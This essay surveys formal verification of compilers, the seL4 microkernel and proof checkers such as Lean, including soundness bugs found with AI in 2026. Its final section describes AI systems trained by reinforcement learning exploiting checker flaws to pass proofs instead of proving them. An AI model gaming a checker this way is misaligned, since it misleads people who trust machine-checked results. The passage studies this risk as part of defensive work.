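CakeML also compiles itself. A compiler is a program that must itself be compiled before it can run. The ordinary OCaml compiler compiles CompCert, and a bug there could make the CompCert that people run differ from the one that Leroy and colleagues proved correct. CakeML's developers instead ran their compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, which gave them a theorem about the compiler's own machine code. Its users still have to trust the proof kernel, the formal description of the processor, the code that connects programs to the operating system, and the hardware.

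It is unclear how much safer this makes CakeML in practice. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that the OCaml compiler has compiled thousands of programs, so its users have probably found most of the bugs that matter, whereas a code generator made for a few verification projects gets much less use. They also note that CakeML had a problem on MIPS-64 processors much like CompCert's 16-bit error.

A longer proof also cannot make up for a fact missing from the formal model. Apple's operating system reserves a register called x18. Rinard's compiler stored values there, and an ordinary test exposed the mistake. The formal model described only the processor, which has no such rule, so a proof could easily have missed the mistake.

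### GCC and LLVM in 2026

Ordinary compilers still miscompile programs, and AI has made the bugs much easier to find. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI models to write a random tester for ptxas, the compiler that produces machine code for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Within three days Lebar had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80, though some had the same cause.

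Lebar then asked Claude to look for mistakes in LLVM's source code, with 50 agents working at a time. They reported almost two bugs a minute in the part that produces code for ordinary PC processors, and the rate had not slowed when Lebar stopped them. The afternoon's work cost more than $10,000. Lebar had reviewed only about a fifth of the reports, and the agents were sometimes wrong. In one serious bug, LLVM could split a single write to memory into two, so another part of the program might occasionally read half of the old value and half of the new one.

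GCC has bugs too. In February, Bernstein (2026) posted a program of a few lines and reported that GCC 14.2 miscompiles it for 32-bit PCs, even at the lowest level of optimisation.

CompCert's developers also continue to fix bugs, and they describe those fixed in the February 2026 release as few and minor. In March 2026 they announced that CompCert had qualified for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, the makers of critical flight software could count their choice of compiler towards the evidence regulators require.

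### How fair is the comparison?

Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. That comparison overstates CompCert's advantage, because GCC and LLVM handle several languages and far more kinds of processor, and they have many more users to report bugs.

They also optimise more, and Regehr (2026), who helped write Csmith, observes that most of the bugs random testing finds in major compilers are in their optimisers. According to CompCert's website, the code it generates runs at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, but about 15% slower than GCC's code at the second level of optimisation. Monniaux and Six mention that the seL4 kernel ran too slowly when compiled with CompCert. seL4's developers instead check the machine code that GCC produces.

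An ordinary compiler with its optimiser turned off can do about as well on random tests as CompCert does while optimising. After the original study, one of Csmith's developers gave a million new programs to CompCert 2.0 and another million to CompCert 2.1, and neither version miscompiled any. With optimisation off, GCC failed once in the first million, and LLVM's C compiler never failed.

Even a million successful tests show only, with 95% confidence, that a compiler fails on fewer than about three random programs in a million. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, LLVM 2.8 miscompiled about two in a million with its optimiser on, so on this measure it would be hard to distinguish from CompCert.

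But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, and a compiler can quickly become good at passing one kind of test. Regehr tested a C compiler that Claude had written without any proofs, and at first it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith. After an AI agent fixed 11 bugs that Regehr had found with a different random tester, the compiler passed about 200,000 programs from each tester. Regehr still expects it to contain more basic bugs in parts of C that neither tester covers. Similarly, Lebar's agents showed that LLVM's good results on Csmith's programs did not mean that few bugs remained. A proof avoids this weakness because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tests.

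*Keel* (2026) makes a more even comparison, although it concerns proof checkers instead of compilers. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and Keel, which its developers had proved sound, checks proofs that such programs are safe. The developers randomly altered valid proofs to make about 64 million test cases, and gave them to Keel and to an unproved checker that does the same job. Keel never crashed, froze or misused memory. The tests exposed at least five bugs in the other checker, and a proof of only 180 bytes made it read from an invalid address. Keel's developers ran the test themselves, but differences in purpose or features can hardly explain the result.

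The most convincing comparison may be within CompCert. The same project produced both its proved and its unproved parts, so differences in programmers' skill probably don't explain where the bugs were. The unproved parts are a small share of the compiler, yet they and the formal descriptions contained nearly all the known miscompilation bugs. These parts may simply be harder to get right, because they have to match a standard written in English and the behaviour of real processors. But optimisation is hard too, and GCC had most of its bugs there.

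So the evidence supports the claim that proof has removed almost all miscompilations from the part of a compiler it covers, including the optimiser, where ordinary compilers have many. The evidence does not show that engineers could do the same for a compiler as large as GCC or LLVM. According to the announcement of a talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming languages conference, a full proof is still out of reach for most compilers in everyday use.

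## Has the proof of the seL4 microkernel held up in use?

An operating system's kernel decides which program runs next and which memory and devices each program may use. It runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where no other software can restrain it. The kernel can keep a bug in a web browser from damaging other programs, but a bug in the kernel itself may let an attacker get past every protection above it, because the kernel enforces them all.

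In a conventional system such as Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code all run in this privileged mode. A microkernel contains only the mechanisms that need the privilege, and everything else runs as ordinary programs that the kernel isolates from each other. A bug in an audio driver may then silence the sound but can't corrupt the program that steers the vehicle. seL4 controls access through *capabilities*. Each capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a page of memory, and gives the holder certain rights over it.

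A well-designed microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough to verify. Early microkernels were slow because programs constantly have to send each other messages through the kernel. In 2009 Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for one message in seL4, compared with 206 for a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code. At the time, the proof did not cover the fast message code, but it now does on Arm processors.

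### From the specification to the C code

Klein and colleagues described the kernel three times in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification defines what each call to the kernel does, mostly using sets, lists and functions. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The designers wrote it as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which they wrote by hand for speed and read into Isabelle using a formal model of the C language.

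They then proved that each description refines the one above it. For each pair, they defined when a state σ of the abstract description matches a state s of the detailed one. For example, a set of runnable tasks may match several linked lists in memory. They proved that

if σ matches s, and the detailed description can go from s to s′, then the abstract description can go from σ to some σ′ that matches s′.

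So if the two start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. In the model, programs running on the kernel can change any data they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Most of the work went into *invariants*, facts that are true before and after every call to the kernel. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. Some of them justify shortcuts in the code. For instance, the kernel must not reuse a region of memory while anything still refers to the objects there. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so the kernel checks a single pointer, which shows whether further capabilities have been derived from the capability to that region. A chain of invariants establishes that if there are none, no references remain.

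Engineers later proved that the specification enforces *integrity*, meaning a program cannot change data without authorisation, and *confidentiality*, meaning it cannot learn information without authorisation. Automatic tools extend the proof to the compiled machine code by comparing it with the C source, so on some processors users don't have to trust the compiler. seL4's developers acknowledge that two of these tools offer less assurance than Isabelle.

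The security theorems apply only to systems that people have set up correctly. Two programs with write access to each other's memory are not isolated, whatever the kernel does. The confidentiality theorem applies only between *domains*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a fixed timetable. Until 2026, developers had to build a single timetable into the kernel for the whole life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has since verified a version that can switch between timetables, for example from long turns during start-up to short ones afterwards.

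### What the proof cost and which bugs it found

The original proof, which the team completed in July 2009, was far longer than the kernel:

| Part | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, from 5,700 lines of Haskell | about 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
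| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 55,000 lines | 3 person-years |

The team spent another nine person-years on tools and libraries, bringing the total effort for the proof to about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and programming the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel to take only six person-years. Kernel and proof together would then take about twice the effort that a standard formula predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size.

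Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for PC processors had exposed 16 bugs in that code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated after a change. On Arm, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF if no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code compared the result with zero. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

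The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, since the 16 bugs were found mostly by people using the kernel and not through a determined search. But the executable specification had been tested fairly thoroughly, and a surprisingly large share of the bugs that the first proof revealed in it were also simple typing errors.

None of the bugs in the C code was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first proof had already dealt with those. That proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes were due to bugs, such as missing checks on input from user programs.

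The proof also adds to the work of changing the kernel. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and program and less than a week to prove. Another feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants about capabilities throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. By 2022 the proofs had grown to more than a million lines, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022).

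### Is the specification short enough to trust?

seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as the C code. At the illustrative rate of one error per 1,000 lines, it would contain about five errors. Klein and colleagues imagined a cynic who objects that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They conceded this, but pointed out that the specification is only a third as long as the C code when both are written in Isabelle's notation, and that its concepts are simpler.

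The security proofs deal better with errors in the specification. Suppose the specification mistakenly let a program write to a page of memory for which it had no capability. The C code could implement this mistake faithfully, and the proof of functional correctness would still succeed, but the proof of integrity would fail. To trust seL4's integrity, then, people have to check that the definition of integrity is right and that its conditions fit their system, but they don't have to find every error in the specification's 4,900 lines.

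This protects only the properties that somebody has proved. If the specification required a call to return an unhelpful error message, neither security proof would reveal that flaw.

### No defects in verified code

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of tests and use. They also report no integrity defects in verified code since they finished the integrity proofs. The claim comes from the project itself, but the code and proofs have been open to everyone since 2014, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

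"Verified code" means the C code that the proofs cover, in particular *configurations*, which are combinations of a processor type and a set of features. The proofs that exist differ a good deal between processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's announcements from 2026 and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, an overview by the research group that created seL4:

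| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, able to run guest operating systems | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with extra real-time features | yes, since June 2026 | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | yes | no | no |

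No proof covers seL4 when a single kernel runs across several processor cores, or the features that let seL4 host guest operating systems on x86. Proofcraft is working on a different multicore design, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

People have found serious bugs in the unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash on multicore Arm systems that host guest operating systems. It was caused by a null pointer, a kind of error that the proof rules out in verified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) announced a fix for another crash, on x86 systems with guests, that had been present since version 4.0.0. The most serious bug became known in July 2026. According to the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a malicious guest on x86 could run code of its choice inside the kernel with help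 from the program that manages the guest.

These bugs make the clean record of the verified code more impressive, because largely the same community maintains both. But as with CompCert, the unverified parts may be harder to get right.

A functional correctness defect in verified code would have meant that Isabelle had accepted a bad proof or that the formal model of C was wrong. The record is therefore good evidence that neither has gone wrong in a way that matters. It is weaker evidence of how often a verified seL4 system misbehaves, because the developers do not count failures they trace to an assumption of the proof.

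### When an assumption was false

seL4's developers have found small defects in every class of unproved code that verified configurations depend on. Some of these assumptions concern start-up code, hand-written assembly and the hardware. Another concerns the cache, a small, fast memory in which the processor keeps copies of recently used data. The kernel sometimes has to tell the processor to write these copies back or discard them. The proof assumes that such operations do not affect the kernel's own behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly.

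The proof did not hold up on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough rights could keep an out-of-date capability to a page of memory after the page had lost its address. If the program then requested a cache operation on that page, the kernel went ahead without checking, the processor raised a fault, and the system crashed. The seL4 Foundation rated the bug critical when it announced the fix in July 2026. The bug affected every earlier version, including verified configurations. Systems built with either of the project's two standard toolkits were safe, because those toolkits do not give programs the necessary capabilities.

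In 2009 Klein and colleagues wrote that the kernel can never crash as long as their assumptions hold, and that they relied on ordinary testing for the cache operations. So the bug does not contradict the theorem. But the missing check would presumably have been in C code that the proof covers, and it makes little difference to a user whose machine has crashed that the developers classify this as a false assumption.

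The same release fixed a flaw in *context switching*, the step where the kernel saves one task's registers and loads another's. On Arm systems that host guests, the kernel mishandled one register, so a guest could, with the right timing, overwrite a value that another guest was about to read. The Foundation called this a limited compromise of integrity. An integrity proof had covered the 64-bit Arm configuration since April 2025, but it assumes that context switching works.

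Devices can also bypass the kernel. A network card can write incoming data straight into memory through *direct memory access*. The kernel's usual protections apply only to programs running on the processor, so a faulty driver could make the card overwrite the kernel itself. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so engineers who want the guarantee for a whole system have to verify the drivers too. Many processors include a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account.

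Another, less visible gap is the proofs' assumption that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, even though the kernel controls the tables that map addresses to memory. The developers proved a list of conditions that justify this assumption, but Isabelle did not check that the list was complete, so they ask users to trust that it is.

### Timing channels and Spectre

The confidentiality theorem rules out information passing between domains through anything in the formal model. The model includes memory and registers, but not how long an operation takes. Suppose two programs share a cache. When one uses a lot of memory, it pushes the other's data out of the cache, and the other can detect that its next accesses are slower. The first program can use this *timing channel* to send a secret, one bit at a time, without writing to memory that the second can read.

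Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, uses timing channels to read data that a program should keep secret. Suppose kernel code checks that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. Before the check finishes, a fast processor predicts that the position is valid and starts on the next instructions. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. If the address of that data depended on a secret, an attacker can work out part of the secret by timing later accesses to memory.

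A proof that the code never reads outside the array remains valid, because in the formal model no read follows a failed check. The model does not describe what the processor executes speculatively before the check is resolved. seL4's developers acknowledge that their model omits some channels. They say only the confidentiality proof assumes that it omits none, so timing channels do not weaken the theorems about functional correctness and integrity.

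A kernel can close some timing channels by giving each domain its own part of the cache and clearing any other state the processor retains before the next domain runs. Researchers at UNSW Sydney call this *time protection*, and they have been trying to verify it for seL4. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), one of them, Rob Sison, describes a new approach that removes the main reason earlier attempts kept breaking the existing proofs. The work was still under way in September 2026. Even a finished proof would need an accurate account of the state the processor retains, which manufacturers do not usually publish in full.

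### AI and seL4 in 2026

Later in 2026 the project released seL4 17.0.0, after an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in that release, but did not say whether AI models had found them. The Foundation said the problems were in unverified configurations and in the unproved parts of verified ones. That fits the earlier record, but it would be stronger evidence if the Foundation had also said how hard anyone had searched the proved code.

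AI could also help to close the gaps by reducing the work that proofs require. Researchers already test AI provers on seL4's proofs, and *PROMISE* (2026) uses 223 of its theorems as a benchmark. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to re-prove a seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities. Both models identified the project the theorem came from but misused one of its standard proof commands, and they still failed after several rounds of error messages.

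Those models are now out of date, and a result from September suggests how quickly the limits have moved. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. Claude Code helped to write about 1.6 million lines of proof in Rocq, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The original seL4 proof needed about 20 per line, although the xv6 proof extends down to machine instructions. People still planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor on which the proof relies.

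## What if the program that checks the proofs is wrong?

CompCert's theorem is only as trustworthy as Rocq's proof kernel, and seL4's is only as trustworthy as Isabelle's. A proof kernel is itself a program written by people who make mistakes, and a mistake that lets it accept a false statement is called a *soundness bug*. Lean's developers had seen few soundness bugs before 2026, when AI models began to find them quickly.

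### Why one contradiction is enough

Logicians use the name *False* for a statement that can never be true. If a checker accepts a proof of False, or proofs of both a statement and its negation, every other statement has a proof the checker will accept.

Suppose a checker has accepted both "this piece of text is empty" and "this piece of text is not empty". The ordinary rules of logic then allow a proof of any other claim, such as "this flight controller never fails". Since the text is empty, it is true that the text is empty or the controller never fails. But the text is not empty, so the controller never fails.

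Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a real contradiction in Lean to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, while Anthropic's genuine Lean proof takes 13 million lines. The contradiction came from a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the starting position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty piece, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

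Ilunga's proof used an option that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, so Lean's kernel was not at fault here. The option adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom when a user checks what the theorem depends on. A soundness bug in the kernel is worse because no such warning appears.

A flaw in the kernel that checks the proofs does not make earlier theorems false. A proof that doesn't rely on the flaw is as good as before, and once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can use it to recheck the old proofs.

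### Protected theorems and stored proofs

Robin Milner designed the first of the two classic defences against soundness bugs in the 1970s, for a proof assistant called Edinburgh LCF. As the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* explains, only a small section of the code can make logical inferences, and the rest of the code has to use that section to make them.

Milner created a programming language, ML, for this purpose. In ML a programmer can define a type of data and list the only functions that may create it. Milner defined a type called "theorem" that only functions implementing the rules of logic can create. One of these functions takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". People can write any program they like to search for proofs, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. ML rejects any program that would create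 one any other way.

This design also saves memory. A theorem can't exist in the system unless it has been proved, so the computer can discard the steps of the proof. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel's *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* describes Milner's kernel as the foundation of Isabelle, and the proof assistants HOL4 and HOL Light use the kernel too.

Lean and Rocq instead store each proof as a complete record, called a *proof object*. Their kernels check the record, and so can any other program that implements the same rules. A suspicious reader therefore doesn't need to trust the kernel that came with the proof assistant, or even run it. The records can be enormous.

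The two designs also tend to differ in how much the kernel contains. Mathematicians and programmers often define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such *inductive types*, including nested ones like a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, developers construct these types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. A mistake in the construction makes a proof fail but cannot create a false theorem.

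Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that this makes the HOL systems safer, although the constructions are very tedious. Paulson, who created Isabelle, recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and says that Isabelle has had few bugs, though more than those two. In a 2016 message that Ken Kubota later quoted on Isabelle's mailing list, Makarius Wenzel warned users that it was wrong to assume any prover built on Milner's design was 100% correct.

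Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that Rocq had periodic soundness bugs because many complicated features interact in its kernel. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly for this reason. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history, but Lean 4 replaced that kernel with a new one.

### The bugs of 2026

In March, an AI-assisted search led by Tristan Stérin found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The bugs behind these proofs don't undermine CompCert's theorem unless its proof uses one of them, which is unlikely. But the result suggested that keeping Lean's kernel simpler was a good decision.

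Lean had a similar failure in July, involving the *Collatz conjecture*. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle this for nearly a century. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

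Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the details in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). To handle a nested inductive type, the kernel first translates it into simpler types. The translation could drop parts of the original definition, and the kernel never checked those parts, so a proof could contain nonsense there without being rejected. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

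nanoda did check those parts. But the old version had an unrelated bug: it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place where the official kernel didn't look. nanoda's bug had become known, and Bailey's project had fixed it, about a week before the report to Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not exclude that the AI model had seen the earlier bug report.

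The official notice, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem. An ordinary Lean file could not, because it first passes through a much larger program, the *elaborator*, which would have caught the error. Kumar's proof bypassed the elaborator. Some people suggested blocking that route, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's stored files directly. A kernel has to reject bad proofs wherever they come from. Otherwise the elaborator becomes part of the trusted computing base, which defeats the purpose of a small kernel.

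Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel for more bugs, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's page for the August release, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the one from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could make the official kernel accept an invalid proof even if it ran separately on an exported copy of the proof, the procedure Lean's developers recommend for untrusted work.

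In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three further routes to a proof of False, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. To save time, it remembered which pairs it had found equal and combined them, so that "a equals b" and "b equals c" gave "a equals c". This sounds harmless, but the kernel's test does not recognise every equality, so its answer about a and c could depend on which comparisons it had already made. A carefully built input could use this to create a definition whose parts contradicted each other.
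- One test gave the answer "no" when it should have rejected the input altogether. As a result, the kernel skipped a later safety check.
- Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a program runs, counts how many references there are to each object. The counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data.

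The same release stopped supporting old versions of a widely used library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in that library could also make Lean accept wrong results. Users who trusted the kernel had therefore been relying on the library to be correct too.

### Does a second checker help?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson wrote that, to Paulson's knowledge, no independent checker had ever detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding when the main car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either and that the strain of towing it caused the breakdown. Paulson's point about the strain was that only systems with proof objects seem to need so much in their kernels.

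De Moura replied on 1 August that independent checking still works. Kumar's proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and the up-to-date nanoda no longer had its half. De Moura's practical advice was to keep both checkers current. The bugs that Lean's developers documented over the summer allow a fairer test than the Collatz proof alone:

| Flaw in the official kernel or its runtime | What other checkers did |
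|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of nested types (July) | An older nanoda accepted the Collatz proof because of its own bug; lean4lean had the same flaw as the kernel |
| Other mistakes that Selsam found (August) | nanoda caught all of them |
| Combined equalities (September) | nanoda caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote |
| Wrong answer instead of a rejection (September) | nanoda accepted the bad proof too; lean4lean probably does not have the flaw |
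| Overflowing counter (September) | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

So independent checkers would have stopped most of these attacks, but not all. Their failures fit what Knight and Leveson found about separately written programs. lean4lean, a checker Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, shared the July bug because he had copied that part of its design from the official kernel.

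Paulson's statement still holds in a narrow sense. People found these bugs by looking for them and then gave the resulting proofs to nanoda. There is no well-known case of nanoda rejecting a proof that somebody published in good faith. But that may only mean that proofs written in good faith rarely trigger a soundness bug, which leaves a second checker little to catch. Paulson's criticism of large kernels is harder to answer, because the July bug was in the kind of machinery that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel.

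### A checker that comes with a proof

Developers can also formally verify the checker itself. Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean, but in August the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thought finishing the proof would have exposed the July bug.

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wanted something sooner. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls asking Claude on 30 July for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, much as a validator checks each run of a compiler pass that has not been proved correct. The program checked a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the bookkeeping and extra checks made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up after a few weeks.

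One piece was worth keeping. It builds every inductive type that Lean allows out of five very basic ones, and proves that the result obeys the rules Lean's kernel would otherwise accept without proof. Paulson had recommended something close to this.

By October, Lean came with a verified checker called con-leche. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. It is the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. "Consistent" here has a precise meaning:

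*If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, then that collection has a model in set theory.*

A *model* is a way of reading every expression in Lean as a set. A type becomes a set, and the objects of that type become its members. In Lean, a statement is also a type and its proofs are objects of that type, so each proof becomes a member of the statement's set. False becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would become a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

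The theorem covers all inputs, including ones an attacker has designed. It rules out mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, where most of the 2026 bugs were. It would also have revealed a contradiction in the logic itself if nested inductive types had caused one.

A program that rejected every proof would also be consistent, just as a function that always returns an empty list can satisfy a bad specification of sorting. Only using con-leche can show that it accepts the proofs people need. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and, despite being verified, executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

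The proof leaves several things for users to trust:

- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory in which it builds the model is free of contradictions.
- **The official kernel.** Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and that kernel has had soundness bugs.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The proof is about con-leche's source code. Lean's compiler turns this into machine code, which then depends on Lean's runtime and its library for large numbers. A mistake like the overflowing counter could still do harm.

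Relying on the official kernel is less circular than it sounds, because a soundness bug in the kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof used it, and other checkers can check that proof too. Being able to recheck a stored proof is useful here in a way that Paulson's comparison with a spare car leaves out.

To reduce the dependence on Lean's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, made it possible to prove that the translation refines con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to contain the same bug, so a proof that passes both programs is well protected against compiler bugs. This is the argument for N-version programming, but it is stronger here than usual because the two programs share an algorithm that has been proved correct, and only the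 compilers and runtimes have to fail differently.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

con-leche soon had an important job. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read it all in a day, and after the summer's bugs an acceptance by the official kernel alone would have left room for doubt.

Sutherland (2026) logged the first checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checker nanoda accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 threads. Another, con-leche, accepted almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A third, lean4lean, checked the 175,187 files one at a time. It accepted all but five, which exceeded its limit on the number of steps, and accepted those when Sutherland raised the limit.

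The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest release of Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one inductive type in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Giving no verdict is the right behavior for a checker that reaches something it can't handle. Extending an unverified checker during such an event would be risky, because the new code might accept a false proof. With con-leche, the developers have to extend the consistency proof along with the program.

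The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then the official kernel, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted it. They all checked an exported file containing only the proof, so no program hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere. The communities also confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, because Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains.

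A flaw in the checkers could have produced a false result here only if Alpöge's proof relied on a different weakness in each of several programs, including two whose algorithm has a consistency proof, or if all the programs shared a false assumption.

### Where the checking ends

A proof that a program is correct needs a checker, and a proof that the checker is correct needs another checker. Paulson's preferred example, Candle, which Kumar helped create, is a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof. It runs on CakeML, so the proof extends to the machine code. But another proof assistant, HOL4, checked that proof, so we still have to trust HOL4's kernel.

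A checker also cannot end the series by certifying itself. If con-leche had a flaw that let it accept a proof of False, it could also accept an invalid proof that it had no flaws.

Kurt Gödel proved a deeper version of this in 1931. A consistent formal system that has clearly stated rules and can express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can, because it can prove everything, so a system's proof of its own consistency would not be evidence that it is consistent.

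This is why con-leche's theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. If developers could prove that assumption in Lean, they could combine the proof with con-leche's theorem to prove, within Lean, that Lean's own logic is consistent. Gödel's result rules this out unless Lean is inconsistent. They could prove the assumption in a stronger system, but they would then have to assume that this system is consistent.

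The assumption is at least familiar. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes work from 1997 that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's and back. The translation back needs the usual axioms of set theory plus some that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets, called *inaccessible cardinals*. With those axioms added, if either set theory or Lean's logic contained a contradiction, so would the other. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer connection. A statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in this extended set theory.

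Such assumptions can fail. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. The axioms that mathematicians adopted afterwards exclude it, and in more than a century of work no one has found a contradiction in them. That is strong evidence that the axioms are consistent, but it comes from experience, like the seL4 project's record of no defects in verified code.

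The assumptions about machines are less certain. Compilers, memory and processors do fail, and no theorem in set theory can show that a particular computer carried out con-leche's instructions correctly. People can run the check on different hardware with different compilers, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, and each run makes an undetected failure less likely. Verification replaces trust in a complicated checking algorithm with trust in a few things that many people use for other purposes.

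### Accidents and deliberate searches

How much a soundness bug matters depends on where the proofs come from. If the bad proofs are honest mistakes and a checker accepts one in a million of them, two such checkers that fail independently would both accept only one in a trillion.

These numbers don't apply if somebody is looking for a proof that the checkers will wrongly accept. A person or program that knows of one flaw in each checker can write a single proof that exploits both, and the checkers will accept it every time. Kumar's Collatz proof did that. The same problem arises with an AI system trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for each success. If the reward depends on the checker's verdict, training favours anything the checker accepts, and exploiting a soundness bug can be much easier than finding a difficult proof. In the slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics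 in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that such agents will exploit every shortcut.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the people who asked for them intended.

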